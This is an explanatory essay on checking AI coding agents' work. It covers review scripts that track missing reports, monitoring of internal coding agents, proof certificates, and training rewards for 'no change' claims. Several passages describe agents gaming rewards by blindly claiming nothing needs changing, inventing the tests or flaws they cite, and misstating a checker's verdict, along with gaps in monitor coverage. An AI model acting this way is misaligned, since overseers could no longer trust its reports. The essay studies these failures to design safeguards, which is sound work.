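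Error messages in this system also lost information. An evening summary failed two days in a row, and the error message passed through three steps that each removed details about the cause. The alert that reached a person contained nothing to act on. In a system of agents, the next reader of such a message is often another model, which may invent an explanation.

A tool can also report success without doing what the agent asked. If the reviewer asks for all orders with gift cards, the tool might ignore the filter and return the latest fifty orders with a success code. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) calls this a silent failure and tests for it by changing the filter value. If the results stay the same when they should change, the tool has probably ignored the filter.

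Checking what an agent did can also miss what it left out. If an agent never fetches some of the orders, its total can still be right for the orders it did fetch. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) first recomputed the totals in agents' answers from the data the agents had received. In 120 new runs, with the checks fixed beforehand, this caught 54 percent of failures. Adding a check that the agent had made every call the task required raised the figure to 93 percent, with no false alarms in the 64 correct runs. This second check needs a list of required calls, which is easier to write for routine tasks than for an open-ended code review.

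Even when a check works, the model reporting its verdict can reverse it. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) studies models that report the results of automatic solvers. A monitor that has only the model's answer can check it for internal consistency, but a model that misstates the verdict and draws the matching conclusion will pass. Comparing the conclusion with the solver's actual verdict catches every reversal, almost by definition. This is a good reason for a merge script to read the checker's own output instead of another agent's summary.

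IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents leaves out less than 0.1 percent of traffic, mainly in unusual or local set-ups. The low figure is reassuring, but agents may be more likely to behave unusually in those set-ups. A comment on **How we monitor internal coding agents**, a 2026 post by an OpenAI author, notes that the monitor flags everything that employees had reported independently. This is good evidence that the monitor catches problems employees notice, but only weak evidence that it catches the rest.

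Better reporting would not have prevented every recent failure. The AI Corner, a newsletter, quotes an April 2026 Anthropic review describing faults that had passed tests and several human and automated code reviews. Those checks apparently ran and missed the faults, so the remedy is to make the checks more likely to catch them.

### A review system that notices missing reports

The shop's script knows only two states, "comment" and "no comment". It needs at least six:

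| State | Meaning | What the script does |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Every required check finished and found no problem | Merges the edit |
| Problem found | At least one check found a problem | Returns the edit to the agent that wrote it |
| Incomplete | The reviewer finished only some of the required checks | Requests the remaining checks |
| Error | The reviewer crashed or lacked access | Tries once more, then alerts a person |
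| Missing | No report arrived before the deadline | Tries once more, then alerts a person |
| Expired | The pass no longer applies | Requests a new review |

The reviewer can't report that its own report is missing, so the script has to keep a list of the reports it expects. It should make that list from the edits. If the reviewer supplied the list, an edit it never received would be missing from both the list and the results, and the script couldn't detect the omission.

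A pass must be an explicit report that identifies the version of the code and the checks that ran. The script marks the review as incomplete if any required check is missing from the report, even if the reviewer called it a pass.

The default rule decides what the system does when no report arrives. For a new edit, the safe default is usually to wait, since the old program is still running. For a monitor on the shop's payment service, shutting down the service whenever a report is late might do more harm than most faults would, so the better default is to keep it running, alert a person, and record that nobody has confirmed it is working. Neither default counts a missing report as a pass.

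A pass should expire when someone changes the code or specification it covers, or when the reviewer fails a test or misses a scheduled one. A fixed time limit is also useful, because outside conditions such as tax rules can change even when nobody edits the program.

Now suppose the reviewer's password expires at midnight. At 02:10 an agent submits an edit that introduces a three-euro error on orders that combine a gift card with a discount.

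In the original design, the reviewer fails to log in and stops, leaving an error in a log that nobody reads. At 02:40 the script finds no comments, merges the edit and records "review passed". The morning summary lists no problems. When a customer complains a week later, a support agent relies on that record to answer that the total is correct, even though no review took place.

In the better design, the script records at 02:10 that a report on this version is due by 02:40. None arrives, so the script restarts the reviewer, waits another thirty minutes and marks the report as missing. The edit stays out of the program. At 09:00 a developer sees that the reviewer has been unable to log in since midnight and renews the password. After a delay of about seven hours, the reviewer runs, tests an order with a gift card and a discount, and finds the error.

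### When there are too many reports

Requiring a report for everything can have the same effect as silence, because people stop reading the reports. 6abc reported that before the Fort Totten collision, the Washington Metro's signalling system failed to recognise trains about 3,000 times a week, and that Metro treated this as a minor issue. The failure that concealed a stopped train did not stand out among so many others.

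In the shop, a program should therefore read the routine passes, and people should see only the exceptions. Retrying a failed report before alerting anyone removes many false alarms. If brief network trouble stops 2 percent of 200 daily reports, a developer gets four alerts a day. One retry reduces that to about one alert every 12 days, if the second attempt is independent of the first. When the cause persists, as with an expired password, both attempts fail and the developer still gets an alert.

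Alerts can also vary with how reliable the check is. In **Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures**, the system retries when a result looks suspicious. If the retry fails too, the system either withholds the result or only warns the agent, depending on the check's estimated false alarm rate. This rate is 1/(n + 2) for a check that held on n examples known to be good, or 1 percent after 98 examples. A new check starts at 50 percent, so it can only warn until it has a record.

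People also need a sign that the program reading the reports is still working. It can send a short daily message that accounts for every edit, for example 200 edits, of which 181 passed, 11 had problems, seven were incomplete and one had no report. If these counts add up to less than the number of edits made, some edits have disappeared from the system. If the message doesn't arrive, a second program on a different server should alert someone, since a busy developer may not notice its absence. The second program could fail too, but the silence would go unnoticed only if both were down at once.

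Waiting for missing reports also takes time, and a team with a deadline will want a way around the rule. Providing one openly is better than having developers turn off the reviewer. The script can let a named person merge an edit without a review, as long as it records "merged without review" instead of "passed" and lists the edit for later review.

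## What a no-change certificate should contain and how to train agents to give one

A merge script can require a finished review, but it can't check the reviewer's verdict without the right kind of evidence. Computer scientists know how to produce such evidence for many problems, including some where the answer is that no solution exists.

### Answers that come with a witness

A certifying algorithm returns each answer with a witness, evidence that lets a simple program, the checker, confirm that that answer is right. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) reports more than 100 known examples.

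One of the simplest certifying programs determines whether a teacher can split a class into two groups so that no two children who quarrel end up together. An ordinary program answers only yes or no. If the certifying program answers yes, it also prints the two groups, and the checker confirms that every quarrelling pair is separated. If it answers no, it prints a ring of an odd number of children, each of whom quarrels with the next. Neighbours in the ring would have to be in different groups, so the groups would have to alternate around it, which is impossible with an odd number. The teacher can see that this ring rules out a split without knowing how the program found it, or why every class that can't be split contains one.

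A witness can also show that something is absent from a text. To prove that "cat" does not occur in "cacao", a program lists one mismatched letter for each of the three places where "cat" could start: the third letter, the first and the third. An agent could show in the same way that no file still calls the old rounding function, but the checker might as well repeat that search, which is quick. Witnesses are most useful when an answer is much harder to find than to check.

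### When the answer is that nothing exists

An agent could also use a logic solver, a program that looks for values meeting a set of conditions, to search for an order for which the invoice program breaks the rounding rule. If the solver finds one, anybody can print that invoice to check. A result that no such order exists would support a no-change claim, but it comes with no example to check, and a bug in the solver could produce it by mistake.

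Modern solvers deal with this by printing a proof. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a tiny example, which amounts to four conditions on two switches, x and y:

1. x is on or y is on.
2. x is on or y is off.
3. x is off or y is on.
4. x is off or y is off.

No setting meets all four conditions, and the proof takes two steps. First, x must be on, because if it were off, condition 1 would require y to be on and condition 2 would require y to be off. Second, with x on, conditions 3 and 4 contradict each other in the same way. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checker can follow the proof without searching. According to *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025), the main tracks of the annual competition for such solvers have required proofs for several years.

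Pandey (2026), in *The Refutation Gap*, measured how large these proofs are and how long they take to check. He had 121 results, each that a certain circuit was the smallest possible. The circuit itself shows that its size is achievable, but his only evidence that nothing smaller exists was the solver's unchecked answer. When he redid the work with proofs, a separate checker confirmed 111 of the results, and the other ten followed from a simple counting argument. The median proof was 1.1 megabytes, and checking took 1.9 times as long as solving. The largest proof was 301 megabytes and took more than seven minutes to check.

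The checker can be faulty too. Philipp found defects in three proof checkers, including drat-trim, the one Pandey used. These defects may not have affected Pandey's results, but they are a reason to run a second checker. Philipp also found four solvers that wrongly reported that no solution existed, and a fifth whose proofs were valid but refuted a different problem from the one it was given.

Lean, a widely used system for checking mathematical proofs, had similar trouble in August 2026. De Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding faults in Lean's kernel, the part that accepts or rejects a proof. Lean now comes with four more kernels and a command that checks a proof with all of them. Claude wrote one of the four under heavy supervision, along with a proof that this kernel's rules are consistent.

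### Proofs of a different statement

A checked proof covers only the formal statement, which may not be the claim people wanted checked. Around 45 percent of OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts from October 2026 came with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), for about 38 of the 290 theorems with such code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who reads only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers the whole result.

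A formal statement can also be wrong. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows the numbers to be zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. Lean accepts this as a statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the wrong statement may then have a valid proof, as with the specification that a program could satisfy by returning an empty list.

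Checking the statement can take a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Four days after OpenAI's release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena had no reason to expect mismatches beyond the known omissions, but still nobody had checked systematically.

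### A certificate for the invoice ticket

Few bug reports justify a formal proof, but a certificate for an ordinary ticket can have the same main parts: a precise statement, evidence somebody else can rerun, and a list of what the reader still has to trust. Philipp's system attaches such a list, a "trust manifest", to everything it produces. A separate tool compares the list with the shortcuts the code actually takes and rejects the work if they differ.

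Suppose that the customer in March had ordered two items, priced at €14.99 and €8.51, with 15 percent off. The program printed a total of €19.99 instead of €19.97. In June, the agent could close the ticket with this certificate:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The rounding fault in ticket 212 is absent from version a41c9e, so this ticket needs no change to the code. |
| Specification | The shop's billing rules, January edition: apply the discount to each line, round the line to the nearest cent (half a cent rounds up), then add the lines. |
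| Fault on the old version | Version 7be20d, from March, prints €19.99 for the customer's order. The rules give 12.74 + 7.23 = €19.97. |
| Same test now | Version a41c9e prints €19.97. |
| Nearby cases | Every single item from €0.01 to €200.00 with every whole-number discount from 1 to 99 percent, and 500 orders from May with several lines. All totals match a separate calculation from the billing rules. |
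| Planted fault | In a copy of a41c9e, the agent made every line round down. The customer's order still came to €19.97, but the nearby cases exposed the fault. |
| Not checked | Orders that combine a discount with a gift card, because the rules do not state which applies first. Orders in other currencies. |
| How to rerun | One command fetches both versions and repeats every test. The certificate lists the versions of the tools it needs. |
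| Lapses | When anybody changes the billing code or the billing rules, and on 1 July in any case. |

The exact discounted prices are €12.7415 and €7.2335. The March version rounded both up, which made the total two cents too high. The certificate expires on 1 July because the tax authority's new rule takes effect that day and requires rounding only the total. The exact total is €19.975, so the right answer for the same order will then be €19.98 instead of €19.97.

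The tools can change as well. In Lean's early years, a proof written for one version might break in the next, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A certificate that no longer runs may still be correct, but nobody can check it without the right version of the tools.

The gift-card entry is useful even though it reports no test. The agent cannot know the correct total without a rule, which only the shop can supply. The shop can close ticket 212 and open a new one for that question. If the agent had written "all discounts checked", the three-euro error on those orders could have stayed hidden.

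Someone other than the agent has to run the command. In Philipp's system, evidence that an agent produces about its own work does not count, and a separate agent repeats every test from a clean copy. The system also blocks the agents that write the code from editing the specification, though they can report, with evidence, that it seems wrong. The restriction stops them from changing the specification to suit their code, but it doesn't correct a specification that was wrong from the start.

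The agent should not write the specification either. In Google's patch filter, a model describes what a correct fix should look like, and Cambronero and colleagues warn that this description may be wrong and mislead the judge. In the shop, the owner or an accountant should approve the billing rules, and the agent should only cite them.

### How the certificate exposes a half-finished repair

Suppose the developer in April had noticed that totals were too high and made every line round down instead of up. The customer's order would then come to the correct total, €19.97. An agent told to reproduce the bug and change nothing if it was gone would stop there, as agents in FixedBench often did with botched repairs.

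To complete the certificate, the agent also has to try nearby cases. An item at €4.95 with 15 percent off costs €4.2075, which should round to €4.21, but the half-repaired program prints €4.20. The agent can't truthfully complete that part of the certificate, so the ticket stays open and includes the failing example for whoever repairs the code next.

This works only if the nearby cases are well chosen. If the April repair worked only for 15 percent discounts and the agent tried only those, the certificate would look complete but be wrong. The cases should come from the specification, which allows any discount, not from the bug report or the repaired code. When there are too many to run, the checker can draw a sample after the agent has submitted its work, so that the agent can't choose the easy ones.

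The certificate is only a proposal. The 150 botched repairs in FixedBench would be a good first test, because an agent that has to fill in the certificate should leave far fewer of them unchanged.

### Why training favours needless edits

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually depends on whether hidden tests pass. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using test results as the main reward for resolving bug reports whenever a project has tests.

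In benchmarks like SWE-bench Verified, at least one of the tests used for grading fails before the repair, so an agent that leaves the code alone always fails the task. If every training task is like this, "no change needed" never receives a reward, and the agent learns to edit.

Adding tasks whose code is already correct does not solve the problem by itself. The agent earns full marks for leaving the code alone, but also for any edit that doesn't break a test, so it has no reason to prefer leaving it alone.

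Trainers create a more serious problem if they reward "no change" without asking for evidence. On the harder FixedBench tasks, Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 27 percent of the time when it started from broken code and 9 percent when it started from a botched repair. If a training set were split equally among tasks that start from broken code, a botched repair and correct code, with one point for each right outcome, an agent with these success rates that always attempted a repair would average (0.27 + 0.09 + 0)/3, or 0.12 points per task. An agent that always answered "no change needed" without opening a file would average 0.33.

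Penalizing wrong no-change claims helps. In this example, a penalty of more than 0.32 points makes attempting repairs the better of the two strategies. But training should teach agents to check whether the code works, and neither strategy includes that check.

### Mixed tasks, with a reward for evidence

FixedBench's three starting points (broken code, a botched repair and a finished repair) would also work for training. Trainers could score them like this:

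| Starting code | What earns the reward | What costs points |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | A repair that passes the hidden tests | Claiming that nothing needs to change |
| Partly fixed | A completed repair | Claiming that nothing needs to change |
| Correct | Unchanged code with a certificate that passes when a separate program reruns it | A needless change |

The three kinds of task have to look alike at first. If the latest commit is a repair only in the tasks with correct code, the agent will learn to read the version history and skip the tests. So the botched repairs need commit messages as confident as those for the correct repairs.

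Training must reward a no-change certificate only if its evidence holds up. An agent rewarded only for correctly claiming that nothing needs to change could invent the tests it cites as evidence. Training for DeepSeekMath-V2 had a similar problem, because a proof checker rewarded only for giving the right score could invent the flaws it reported.

Wrong labels are another risk. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) notes that hidden tests can reject a correct repair or accept a wrong one. If the tests miss a fault left by a failed repair, the task enters the set as correct code, and the agent is rewarded for missing the fault. Better tests may not be enough to change what the agent learns. In the study, new tests that caught a quarter of the wrongly accepted patches lowered the training reward on those tasks by 13 points. But a comparison model's reward fell by about as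 much when its patches were regraded with the same tests, and performance on new tasks did not detectably change.

### What training experiments have found

Published training experiments address only a closely related problem, which is how to keep repairs small in code that does need to change.

In *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), a model rewarded only for correct repairs produced more of them as training went on, but its edits also kept getting larger. It made sweeping changes that happened to include a solution instead of locating the error.

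In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) compared ways of teaching models restraint. They inserted faults into correct solutions to 400 programming problems, so they knew the smallest repair for each. A model trained to imitate example repairs learned to undo the kinds of fault it had seen but did poorly on others. Reinforcement learning best balanced keeping edits small on unfamiliar faults with preserving the model's other abilities. This suggests that restraint can be taught, although every task required a small edit, so none tested whether a model would leave correct code unchanged.

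The reward in *CROCODIL* (2026) is a simple formula that might carry over to correct code:

reward = similarity to the original code × success when the program runs

Suppose both factors range from 0 to 1. If the code is already correct, leaving it alone scores 1 × 1 = 1, while an unnecessary but harmless edit scores less because it lowers the similarity. If the code is broken, leaving it alone scores 0 × 1 = 0. Leaving the code alone is therefore the best choice exactly when it already passes the tests. A reward for passing tests alone would score the unnecessary edit just as highly. *CROCODIL* used the formula for tasks that call for an edit, so its effect on correct code is a prediction. The formula also relies entirely on the tests to detect faults. If they miss the fault in a botched repair, leaving it in place gets the maximum score.

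Gloaguen and colleagues argue that training should reward verification as well as patches, but they consider it an open question how to reduce action bias without making over-abstention worse. The mixed tasks and the reward for certificates might achieve this, but that still needs to be tested in an experiment.

### Planted faults as an incentive to check

Checking takes time, and training often penalises long runs, so even with mixed tasks an agent may learn to guess that code is correct whenever it looks finished. Planted faults can make guessing score worse than checking.

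Suppose that trainers hide a fault in 5 percent of the tasks that look finished and deduct 10 points each time the agent passes one. The agent has a check that detects 80 percent of these faults. If it skips the check, it loses on average 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points per task. If it runs the check, it still misses a fifth of the faults, which costs 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.1 points, plus the cost of the check itself. Checking is therefore worthwhile as long as it costs less than 0.4 points. In general, the limit is

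s × d × P

where s is the share of tasks with a planted fault, d is the detection probability and P is the penalty.

| Tasks with a planted fault | Detection probability | Penalty | Checking pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 80% | 10 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 80% | 50 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 20% | 10 | 0.10 |

False rejections lower the limit. If the check also flags 10 percent of the correct programs, and each of these leads to a needless change with a one-point penalty, the limit in the first row falls from 0.40 to about 0.31.

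Planting more faults can make blind editing score better than blindly claiming that nothing needs to change. If an edit always removes the fault and a needless change loses one point, then with faults in 5 percent of tasks, an agent loses an average of 0.95 points per task by blindly editing everything and 0.5 by blindly claiming that nothing needs to change. With faults in 10 percent, it loses 0.9 points by editing and 1.0 by claiming, so an agent that avoids checks would learn to make needless changes. Checking would still be better than either if it lost the agent less than 0.7 points, so the trainers also need to keep that loss small.

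The planted faults must resemble real faults, or the agent will learn to recognise only planted ones. Past bugs from the same project are the best source.

This incentive is also only a proposal. The closest thing to it is an experiment in which Philipp planted defects to test his own system's safeguards. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce the system's rules let defects through in six places. He fixed those places and tested them again, which improved the safeguards but did not train the agents to check more carefully.

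### Costs, and certificates that nobody reads

A certificate like the one for ticket 212 might take an agent a few minutes of computing. That is reasonable for a fault that affects thousands of invoices but excessive for a misspelled button label. As with the burden of proof, the amount of evidence a ticket needs should depend on how much harm a missed problem would cause.

Small setup obstacles can matter more than computing time. When Pandey used his usual solver through its standard Python interface, the checker rejected the proofs, so he had to switch to another solver. He also made his circuit certificates work without any extra library, because he expected that most readers would never check one that needed a particular library version.

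Certificates are useful even when no errors are found, though success can make them seem pointless. Without the proofs, Pandey could not have known that none of his 121 results was wrong.

The greater danger is that certificates become boilerplate. A language model can write "nearby cases: various discounts tested, all passed" for any program, whether or not it ran anything. To make this harder, the program that runs the tests, not the agent, should write the results into the certificate. Someone other than the agent should choose the planted fault, since the agent could choose one that crashes the program, which almost any test would catch. The ticket system should reject vague entries, such as a list of nearby cases without the actual orders and totals.

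Teams should also test the system that accepts certificates by giving it some bad ones. Before Philipp protected the final step of one of his checkers, a version with two commands swapped passed formal verification and then printed "verified" for every proof it should have rejected. Lean processed a malformed certificate file of Pandey's and printed the usual line about what the proof relied on, and the file passed all his checks of the mathematics. The shop could submit a copy of an earlier certificate with one total changed to see whether its system rejects it.

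Finally, requiring certificates only for no-change claims could worsen action bias. An agent that has to supply nine entries to leave the code alone, but none to edit it, has an incentive to edit. Edits should therefore require evidence too, starting with a test that shows the fault in the current version. If the agent can't produce that test, it has no grounds for the edit, and if it can't complete the certificate either, the ticket should stay open.
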